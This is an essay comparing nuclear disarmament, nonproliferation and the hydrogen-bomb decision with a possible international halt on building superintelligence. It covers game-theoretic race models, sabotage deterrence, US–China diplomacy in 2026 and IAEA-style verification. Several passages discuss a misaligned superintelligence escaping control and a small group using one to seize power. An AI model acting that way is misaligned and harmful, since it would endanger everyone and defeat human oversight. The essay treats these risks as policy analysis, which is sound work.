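Abstaining from ASI means preventing anyone from building it the first time, which is where efforts to restrain nuclear weapons did worst. The United States built both the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb within a few years of deciding to try. But these are only two cases, and the leading government didn't attempt restraint in either. Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb is good evidence that fear of a rival can override nearly unanimous scientific advice, though it doesn't show whether the Soviets would have accepted a pledge not to build it.

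The success against proliferation is more encouraging, because most NPT members gave up something they did not yet have, as the parties to an ASI agreement would. But this precedent is easy to misapply, because the treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons and stopped others from catching up. An AI treaty on the same model would let the leading developers finish an ASI while keeping everyone else from building one. That might reduce misuse, but it would not reduce the danger that the first ASI is misaligned.

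The fall in warheads is less relevant to ASI itself, since a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. It is more useful as a precedent for limits on AI chips, which governments could also count and reduce in stages. The end of New START shows that such limits can lapse after decades of work when relations between the parties worsen.

South Africa is the only country that has built a nuclear arsenal and then eliminated it. No one has built ASI yet, so supporters of abstention need governments to keep from building it, not to give it up. That is easier than disarming, as long as no government believes that a rival is about to build it.

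## Do the arguments against a world without nuclear weapons also count against refusing superintelligence?

One of the best-known calls to abolish nuclear weapons came from people who had spent their careers relying on them: the former US secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry and the former senator Sam Nunn. In *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007), they argued that deterrence had been essential during the Cold War but was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". New nuclear states lack the safeguards against accidents that the Americans and Soviets built up over years, and deterrence does little to stop terrorists. The four wanted governments to adopt the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons and start with more immediate steps, such as longer warning times, smaller arsenals and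 an end to the production of bomb material.

The journalist Jonathan Schell, who had argued for abolition since the 1980s, wanted governments to commit to it first and work out the difficulties afterwards. His essay *The Power of Abolition* criticises a study by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich and Acton, 2009). The study favoured abolition but mainly examined how states could reach zero safely, and it judged zero too distant for leaders at the time to agree on a route. Schell objected that if nobody considers the reasons for abolition alongside the obstacles, removing the obstacles becomes a precondition for abolition. He wanted people to compare, at every step, the dangers of zero with the dangers of keeping the weapons. Israel's arsenal, for example, gives its neighbours a reason to acquire their own, which could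 expose Israel to annihilation, a far worse outcome than military defeat.

Schell's advice to commit first suits ASI better than it suits nuclear weapons. Governments have put off nuclear abolition for decades and can still choose it, but if they put off a decision about ASI until they have settled every detail of inspection and enforcement, somebody may already have built it.

### Why a world at zero might be less safe

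Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, thought abolishing nuclear weapons would "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III", because they were the only weapons that had ever kept the peace. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* he pointed out that major powers fought one another repeatedly until 1945 and, by his account, have not done so since. He thought nuclear weapons make even reckless leaders careful because leaders who face them worry about survival, while those who fight with conventional weapons worry about losing.

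He also claimed that nuclear-armed states had never fought one another, which is wrong. In *Sagan Responds*, the political scientist Scott Sagan cites the Kargil War of 1999, in which more than 1,000 soldiers died. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before, and Sagan argues that Pakistan's generals sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir because they thought their new arsenal would protect them. The two countries also exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. Neither conflict became a full-scale war, so nuclear weapons may limit the wars they fail to prevent. But deterrence has to work every time, and eighty years is a short record. Sagan notes that the Cold War had many close calls.

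Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, thought deep cuts to nuclear arsenals made sense but doubted that eliminating them would be safe. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) he pointed out that nobody had nuclear weapons in 1939, and that the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. A country that had built them before could do it again much faster, and he guessed that India might need a few weeks or less. He compared such a country to Switzerland, which he said doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

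Schelling argued that in a world without nuclear weapons, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," because each former nuclear power would suspect the others of rearming and would start rearming itself. The first to finish could bomb its rival's laboratories, or threaten to do so unless the rival surrendered. Governments would know this in advance, so they would keep rearmament teams on alert and plan attacks on one another's facilities.

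The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that only the United States and Russia could plausibly hide enough material to rearm quickly, and that the world would not have reached zero unless relations between the two had first improved. The first point is doubtful because, as Schelling noted, enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. The second is reasonable, but relations could later worsen.

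Schell proposed his own answer, weaponless deterrence, in a 1984 book. The nuclear powers would stay ready to rebuild their weapons within weeks, so any country that cheated would soon face other countries' weapons as well. Perkovich and Acton see two problems with these "virtual arsenals". The factories would have to survive an attack, but inspectors would need to know their locations, which an attacker would then know too. A government might also start rebuilding during a crisis just to show resolve, and its rival might race to match it. They distinguish virtual arsenals from a slower "surge capability", where a state would need months to produce weapons. This leaves more time to settle a crisis, but it may do less to reassure countries that used to rely on an ally's nuclear protection.

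### Two states that have both stopped

The same fear could destabilize a moratorium on ASI. Suppose two states have halted development, and the first sees signs that the second secretly resumed a month ago. Inspectors need two months to check. If the first state waits and its suspicion is right, the second will have a three-month head start.

How much this matters depends on how close the two states were to ASI when they stopped. In the table below, a state that restarts needs two years to finish an ASI after an early halt, or three months after a late one. These figures and the inspection time are invented for the example. The nuclear column uses Schelling's guess about India.

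| | Nuclear rearmament | ASI after an early halt | ASI after a late halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from restart to result | A few weeks or less | Two years | Three months |
| Time left when inspectors confirm the cheating | None | 21 months | None |
| Head start needed | Long enough to build a few weapons before the rival has any | Unknown, perhaps many months | Unknown, perhaps weeks if AI is speeding up its own development |
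| Prize for being first | The power to destroy the rival's bomb factories or demand surrender | Possibly lasting superiority, if the ASI obeys | The same |
| What the rival gains by matching it | Mutual deterrence | A second ASI, which may also be misaligned | The same |

After an early halt, the first state can wait for the inspectors to report. It would then have 21 months to pressure the second state, or it could resume its work and finish three months behind. That gap is half the lead over China that Scher and colleagues think American companies have now, though a gap of any size matters more when the next step is an ASI. After a late halt, the second state would finish on the day the inspectors reported, so the first would have to act on suspicion alone. If the first resumed its work, the second would have strong reason to resume too, even if it had not been cheating.

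The late pause that Bostrom favours would leave the leading developers in much the same position as Schell's virtual nuclear powers. The earlier halt that Scher and colleagues want is closer to a surge capability. So Schelling's argument is a serious objection to a late pause between rivals, but a much weaker one to an early halt. But an early halt could end up like a late one if an overhang built up and shortened the time needed to restart.

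The danger of ASI should also make a restart less tempting. A government that rearms gets a weapon it knows how to use, while one that restarts an ASI programme might lose control of what it builds. Suppose a government rates life under the moratorium at 60 out of 100, sole possession of an obedient ASI at 100 and a catastrophe at zero. Restarting looks better to it only if the chance of catastrophe is below 40 per cent. It would keep to the moratorium at a risk of 50 per cent, but would be tempted to cheat if safety research cut the risk to 20 per cent. If it feared that a rival would build ASI first, it would accept a risk above 40 per cent.

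A moratorium could therefore become harder to keep as research done during it succeeds, so the parties have good reason to agree in advance on how to end it together. Schelling tentatively suggested a similar plan for a nuclear crisis, in which both sides would agree to rearm at the same time, each to a small arsenal, under the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament. Two AI powers that no longer trusted each other could likewise resume development openly and at a fixed pace, which would end the moratorium but might avoid a secret race.

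### What keeps the peace now

Waltz's main argument against nuclear abolition does not apply to abstention, because no ASI exists to keep the peace. If every country refused to build one, the nuclear-armed states would keep whatever deterrence they have today. People who agree with Waltz may have a reason to favour abstention. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after an attack, and an ASI that could track submarines or disable missiles might take that ability away from its owner's rivals. A rival that saw this coming might attack before the ASI was finished.

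Someone who wants the United States or another democracy to build ASI first could still make a deterrence argument. An aligned ASI might intercept missiles and find hidden forces so well that no aggressor could hope to win. Unlike nuclear deterrence, this kind of defence would not rest on a threat to kill millions of civilians, and it might also work against terrorists. Perkovich and Acton note in *What's Next?* that the strategist Lawrence Freedman finds it hard to believe that 60 years of nuclear restraint can continue for another 60. If he is right, a country that refused to build ASI might be giving up its best protection for when nuclear deterrence fails.

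That is a respectable case, but it depends on the ASI being aligned, and on its owner surviving the period when rivals can see that it is being built. Citing Waltz in support of it is also awkward, because he valued mutual deterrence, in which neither side can win, whereas AI superiority means that one side can. He thought that other countries had good reason to fear a dominant United States, which by his count invaded six weaker states in the twenty years from 1983, and that only nuclear weapons could restrain it. An American ASI strong enough to deter any aggressor would alarm those countries much more.

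If everyone kept to an agreement not to build ASI, no aggressor would have one. An ASI would then be useful only against threats that armies and nuclear weapons already deter to some extent. The deterrence argument is much stronger if one expects the agreement to fail, because a country without an ASI might face a hostile ASI.

### What nobody can uninvent

People often argue against nuclear abolition on the grounds that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Perkovich and Acton reply that nobody can uninvent anything. Governments banned CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although chemists still know how to make them. The important questions are whether inspectors could confirm that everyone had dismantled their bombs and how far states could reduce the risk of cheating.

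Some knowledge does disappear. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Perkovich and Acton cite, argue that bomb makers depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and cannot fully write down. Making a bomb's components takes highly skilled machinists, even with computer-controlled tools. If a whole generation of them died without training successors, later engineers would have to rediscover the skill.

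The argument that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented does not yet apply to ASI, because ASI has not been invented. Nobody has shown that it is possible, and nobody knows how many more discoveries it would take. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, which made trying to build one much less of a gamble. Refusing to build ASI would keep governments from getting the same assurance about it, an advantage that nuclear abolitionists will never have.

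But nobody can uninvent the network designs, training methods and chips that already exist, and these may be most of what an ASI needs. Tacit knowledge would probably also fade more slowly in AI than in bomb making, where a machinist's skill is lost when he dies. Much of AI developers' skill is written down in code and papers, and existing models can already help with AI research. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, so it fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has the drive can copy it. Hiding the drive would be about as easy as hiding Schelling's plutonium, though using the model for large-scale research would also require a great many chips.

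### Which nuclear decision comes closest?

Refusing to build superintelligence has something in common with giving up existing nuclear weapons, stopping their spread, and the 1949 proposal to forgo the hydrogen bomb.

| | Nuclear disarmament | Nonproliferation | Forgoing the hydrogen bomb | Abstaining from ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist when the parties decide? | Yes | Yes, but only a few states have it | No | No |
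| Who has to hold back? | Every state | Every state that does not already have it | The United States, then the Soviet Union | Everyone able to build it |
| What protection remains? | Conventional forces | Conventional forces and, for some, an ally's nuclear weapons | Atomic bombs | Every existing weapon, including nuclear ones |
| What do the parties give up? | Deterrence and status | The same | A much bigger bomb | Possible military superiority, and whatever cures and wealth only ASI could bring |
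| What might reveal cheating? | Inspections and whistle-blowers | Inspections | A test explosion | Large data centres, but no single unmistakable event |

Deciding whether to refuse superintelligence would most resemble deciding whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had built yet and a rival might have built anyway. The two decisions differ most in their benefits, because the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use. Anyone who refuses superintelligence has to justify giving up, or at least delaying, far more than a weapon, and the nuclear comparison cannot settle whether that is worthwhile.

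Once governments had agreed not to build superintelligence, keeping the agreement would be more like nonproliferation than disarmament. States able to build it would have to refrain year after year, while inspectors monitored a large, lawful AI industry.

Disarmament is the least similar of the three, partly for a psychological reason. In 2006 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, told Parliament that he could not responsibly risk giving up one of the mainstays of the country's security when the future was so uncertain. Perkovich and Acton explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to value something more once one has it. No government has an ASI to lose, but companies and investors have bought chips and data centres in the hope of building one, so loss aversion may still work against abstention, though more among them than in governments.

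Disarmament also allows a compromise that ASI does not, because a single misaligned ASI could be enough for a catastrophe. In a reply that Perkovich and Acton quote, Achilles Zaluar suggests cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to a few hundred weapons and giving them a much smaller role. He thinks this would bring many of the benefits of eliminating them and none of the alleged dangers.

Abstention, like abolition, has the attraction of applying the same rule to everyone. Perkovich and Acton believe that the double standard in today's nuclear rules makes countries without nuclear weapons unwilling to accept stricter inspections. If nobody had an ASI, that complaint would mostly disappear, but a milder version would remain because halting AI development at today's level would leave American and Chinese companies with the best legal models.

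### Separating useful AI from superintelligence

The Non-Proliferation Treaty separates nuclear power from bombs in law, but the two overlap in practice. Only one kind of uranium atom, uranium-235, splits easily enough for either purpose. It makes up 3 to 5 per cent of the fuel in a typical power station and about 90 per cent of the uranium in a bomb. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching uranium for a reactor takes about three-quarters of the work of enriching it for a bomb. The law can still separate them because inspectors can measure the percentage of uranium-235 and reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb.

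AI has no measurement like this. Specialised systems are the easy case, since a program that predicts the shapes of proteins does not become a general intelligence by getting better at proteins. General models are harder, because some of their most useful skills would also help to build an ASI. Companies pay for models that can write software, which is a large part of AI research. A regulator could restrict what people do with such a model or keep all models below a certain level of skill, but could not easily remove a model's ability to help build an ASI without also removing skills that companies pay for.

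Shultz and colleagues wanted to bring uranium enrichment under control and guarantee countries reactor fuel at a reasonable price, so that they could have nuclear power without making their own fuel. A similar bargain for AI would give countries access to advanced models in monitored data centres if they agreed not to train their own. These countries would have to trust the supplier not to cut them off in a dispute. Many might refuse, since states without nuclear weapons already resist new limits on their access to nuclear technology.

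Countries could also misuse what they had built legally. Perkovich and Acton warn of "dishonourable withdrawal", in which a state acquires nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, then leaves the treaty and uses it to make weapons. A state could do the same with data centres built to run chatbots. Perkovich and Acton discuss a remedy from Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the IAEA. Suppliers would sell nuclear equipment only to states that either gave up their right to withdraw or accepted inspections that would continue after they left. Countries that export AI chips could set the same condition.

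Perkovich and Acton argue that people tolerate the risk that civilian nuclear material will end up in bombs largely because they believe the major powers' own weapons would deter cheating. If those powers disarmed, people would want much stricter rules for the nuclear industry. If humanity refused to build ASI, nobody would ever have one to use against a state that cheated, so by the same reasoning the rules for ordinary AI would need to be strict from the start. If a moratorium left more capable models in use, people would benefit more from them, but a state that broke the agreement could finish an ASI sooner. Governments would have to give up some useful AI to get a longer warning time.

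## Would rival states and companies have reason to stop?

An ASI that escaped control would endanger its builder as much as anyone else, whereas the owner of a nuclear bomb that works as designed only has to fear retaliation. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls this danger a public cost and argues that if the cost is high enough, a moratorium could be the selfish choice.

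Some physicists working on the atomic bomb briefly worried about a similar danger, that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Calculations soon showed that the atmosphere would not burn, so nobody had to make that choice, but no comparable calculation exists for ASI.

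### When abstaining is the selfish choice

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build ASI. Each values having the only ASI, and an obedient one, at 1. It values a world in which both abstain at 0.5, a rival's success at 0 and a catastrophe at −1. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Their expected results are then:

- A state that builds alone, with a risk *p* of catastrophe, can expect (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*.
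- A state that abstains while its rival builds can expect −*p*.
- If both build, and the race carries a risk *q*, each can expect 0.5 × (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 0.5 − 1.5*q*.

| Risk with one builder | Risk in a race | Both abstain | Build alone | Abstain while the rival builds | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.35 | Build, whatever the rival does |
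| 30% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.05 | Abstain only if the rival does |
| 30% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.85 | Abstain, whatever the rival does |

At a risk of 10 per cent, both states build and get 0.35 when they could have had 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. At 30 per cent, a state that trusts its rival not to build has no reason to build, but one that expects its rival to build should build too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the last row, the race makes both sides so careless that the risk triples, and each would rather let its rival build alone than build too.

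The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the risk reaches 25 per cent. About three-quarters of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a lower figure. The exact threshold means little because it depends on invented values, but the example shows that two governments with the same goals could make opposite choices just because they disagree about the risk.

A single optimistic state could start a race. If the first state puts the risk at 10 per cent, it will build regardless. A second state that puts it at 30 per cent would have kept to an agreement, but once it knows the first will build, it should build too. It would stay out only if it thought the race carried a risk above about 53 per cent.

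A state that expects to win may also prefer a race to a treaty. If the risk is 10 per cent, any state that puts its chance of winning above two in three would prefer to race. At 30 per cent, even a state certain of winning would rather both abstained.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race. One is that the first ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Without defending either assumption, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to go badly, for three reasons.

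One risk is war, because a rival that feared losing its ability to retaliate might strike before the ASI was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. If the model's weights were poorly secured, the rival could also steal them and catch up cheaply, but securing them well may provoke an attack.

Rivals might not attack if they did not understand ASI, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States could try to keep its project secret, but the Manhattan Project did not stay secret, and frontier training is hard to hide. A rival might also hold off because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

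Another danger is loss of control. For one country to gain a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve very quickly, because otherwise its rivals would keep up or interfere. But very fast improvement leaves the least time to test whether old methods of control still work. This is a good argument against expecting both a sudden military breakthrough and a comfortable margin for safety.

The third danger is that the few people in charge of a successful project would also have a decisive advantage over their own country. In the United States, they could use the ASI to end the democracy it was supposed to protect. This should worry voters and legislators, but it gives the officials who would control the ASI less reason for restraint.

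Katzke and Futerman conclude that the choice whether to build ASI is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if both abstain but would race if it expected its rival to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both abstain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should abstain if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, so they expect even imperfect inspections to provide enough assurance.

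That conclusion depends on how high a state thinks the risk is. In the earlier example, a state that puts the risk at 30 per cent should abstain only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that its rival will too. At a risk of 40 per cent it needs to be 50 per cent sure, and at 50 per cent only 33 per cent sure. Governments that are very frightened of ASI may therefore accept weak verification, but those that are only moderately worried will need strong evidence that their rivals are abstaining.

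Yudkowsky and Soares make a simpler argument in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They say no government would reject a ban if it understood that ASI would kill everyone, including its own leaders and their children. Even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. They think extinction is far more likely than that, but their argument works only if governments agree, and most AI researchers don't.

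They also argue that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their survival was at stake, and made clear that they would use force, even a leader who still thought ASI was safe would probably not dare to build it. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Such a coalition could deter a small country, but not the United States or China, since it needs both as members.

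### The case for getting there first

Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants democracies to seek agreements with China while keeping their limits on chip exports. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would require any such agreement to deal with the risk of secret cheating.

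According to the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

The strongest reason for this view is that an authoritarian government with an obedient ASI might stay in power for ever, at home and perhaps everywhere else. Katzke and Futerman describe how a rival government might reason. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an ASI if they build one, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if they don't. If they also consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, they will build, even though this puts all of humanity at risk.

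The same beliefs could support an agreement. If a treaty and inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese ASI from 20 per cent to 5, the United States would be safer abstaining. In the two-player example, assuming that a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe doesn't change what a state should do if its rival is abstaining. At a risk of 30 per cent, though, it raises the required confidence from 78 to 88 per cent that the rival is abstaining. Fear of China is therefore a reason to demand better verification before signing, and to race if verification fails, but not to break an agreement that China is keeping.

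This fear weakens the third case in the table. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction, the United States should join even a race with a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, because joining would still leave some chance of a better outcome. Anyone who thinks, as Compton did, that life under a foreign dictatorship would be better than extinction can reasonably favour staying out.

China or the United States might also sign an agreement and then cheat because its leaders doubted the danger. Each government would have to judge what the other privately believes about the risk, and public statements are poor evidence because a government that planned to cheat would also sound worried.

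### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has proposed to stop. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control, and that António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to the UN General Assembly. Trump told the same Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

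The Security Council discussed AI the next day, 23 September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI's rapid progress was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to set up new global institutions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes both men.

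Other Security Council members were also divided. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Russia's delegate agreed that humans must stay in control but wanted each country to set its own rules. Under Russia's approach, nobody could hold a country to a promise not to build superintelligence.

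China is more open than the United States to international rules, but the rules it has asked for would spread AI more widely. Xi Jinping has promoted open-source models and offered to help developing countries build up their own AI. A reader of the KU Leuven essay argued that the race is mostly an American idea, and that China cares more about cheap models and industrial robots than about superintelligence. If so, China would lose less by not building it, and Americans would have less reason to hurry. But Chinese leaders might change their priorities if an American company seemed close to building superintelligence.

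On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them the "AI Dialogue". In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

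Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi also told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But the same day, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said he would oppose "anything to control or stifle" it. Three days earlier, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

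None of these agreements limits what anyone may train. They could still be useful, because governments that can explain an accident to each other are less likely to mistake it for an attack or a secret project. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 did not limit any weapons either, but less than two months later the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. They had already been negotiating over tests for years, whereas the United States and China have not begun to negotiate a halt.

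Trump's public statements are consistent with a government that thinks the risk is low and its own chance of winning is high. In the two-player example, such a government would prefer a race even if everyone would keep an agreement to stop. Better inspections would not change its mind, but it might reconsider if it saw evidence of greater danger or lost confidence in its lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

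States that don't trust each other might still hold back for fear of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally to missile strikes.

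Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already more or less in this position, because data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke them and keeping large data centres away from cities.

The threat of sabotage under MAIM could restrain even a government that thinks ASI is fairly safe. If the government puts the risk at 10 per cent, building alone is worth 0.8 in the earlier example. Suppose sabotage stops the project 80 per cent of the time and leaves the government with damaged data centres and a result worth 0.4. Building is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 from mutual abstention. If sabotage worked less than 75 per cent of the time, the government would build anyway.

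The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. A rival too far behind to race can expect −0.1 if it does nothing and 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.38, if it tries sabotage, before allowing for the danger of war. It should therefore be willing to accept a risk of catastrophic war of up to about 35 per cent. A rival with an even chance of winning the race can expect 0.35 from racing, so it would accept a risk of only about 2 per cent. The threat is therefore most believable, and most likely to lead to war, when one country is far ahead.

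Critics doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike first. A nuclear launch is also easier to recognise than a dangerous step in AI research, so a government might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late.

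Sabotage may also do little lasting damage. A missile can destroy a data centre, but the developer may have copies of the weights elsewhere, and its researchers will still know what they learned. Rivals would have to keep attacking, or threatening to attack, for as long as they wanted to prevent ASI. The target would have good reason to spread out its computers, hide them or put them underground.

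MAIM is more useful as a way to enforce a treaty than as a replacement for one. A treaty could limit training well below the point of danger, so that governments would not have to guess when to act. It could also provide for inspections and sanctions before anyone resorted to force. Without a treaty, MAIM might keep a country from building ASI for a while, but neither side would have promised to stop trying, and each would have to live with the other's spies and saboteurs.

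### Why companies don't stop alone

Companies face a similar choice, with added pressure from customers and investors. Suppose five companies are racing and the total risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent. If one drops out, the other four carry on and the risk falls only to 28 per cent. The company that left has given up its whole business to reduce the risk by two percentage points. If it was more careful than the others, its departure could even raise the risk, as in the earlier example of a careful company and a careless rival.

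AI companies can lose customers by adding safety restrictions, even before anyone builds an ASI. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The American restrictions presumably exist to prevent hacking, but in this case a company under attack chose a foreign competitor's model because of them.

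Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make its releases safe, but that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company". The measures he asked governments for would not stop the race. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists them: narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, better evaluations, and common standards for testing models.

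Amodei's main answer to competition is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and has new recruits tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. He writes that after other companies hear this from a few candidates, they almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accepts that this can work but replies that a leading company also pushes its rivals to race to superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field and that his method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in first place, which weakens his case for staying at the front.

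Employees can put pressure on their companies in the same way, because skilled researchers are scarce. Amodei's September essay links to a 2026 open letter from employees about pacing frontier AI development. But a researcher who resigns, like a company that drops out, can be replaced. Employees would have much more influence if they acted together across several companies.

An agreement among companies could solve part of the problem, but it would be risky under American antitrust law because competitors who agree to delay a product can look like a cartel. Amodei wants governments to help arrange talks between companies and to grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety.

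Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be "trapped in a race", which he called "the product of choices" the companies had made, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He is right that nobody forced them to enter, but a company that left now would not end the race.

Governments can reduce the competitive pressure on companies, at least at home. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require licences for AI development, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt recursive self-improvement. Such a law would bind all the companies in a country at once, so none would lose customers to a domestic rival by obeying it. He also wants countries to bar companies that break basic safety rules from their markets. This could influence foreign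 companies that rely on those markets, but it would do little to stop a government building ASI for its own use.

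## Could anyone check that nobody is building it?

A licensing law can stop a country's companies from building ASI, but rival governments would still want to check that the country's own government isn't building it in secret. For more than 60 years, the IAEA has checked whether countries keep their nuclear promises, and most proposals for checking promises about AI borrow from its methods.

### How inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium

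The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the uranium or plutonium, so inspectors look for those materials. Inspection is mostly bookkeeping, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Each country without nuclear weapons tells the IAEA where its nuclear material is and how much each site holds. Inspectors visit the sites and check these records by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored material.

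The IAEA calls the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for one bomb a "significant quantity". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to discover a loss of that size before anyone could finish a weapon, so they visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics think these figures are too lax. They argue that a bomb could need only an eighth to a half as much material, and that modern centrifuges work faster than those in use when the agency chose its intervals.

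Inspectors can't measure every container precisely. For the most sensitive material, the agency accepts a 90 to 95 per cent chance of catching a diversion. Suppose a government has a very large number of containers and has taken a little plutonium from one in ten. If inspectors measure 22 containers at random, they have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that is short, and if they measure 29, the chance is 95 per cent. If the government has instead taken a lot from only one in a hundred, inspectors would need to measure about 230 for a 90 per cent chance, so they also make quick, rough checks of many containers.

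As far as anyone knows, no country has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under the NPT's standard safeguards. But Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA didn't notice, because its agreements were designed to cover only declared sites. Some of Iraq's secret work went on in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

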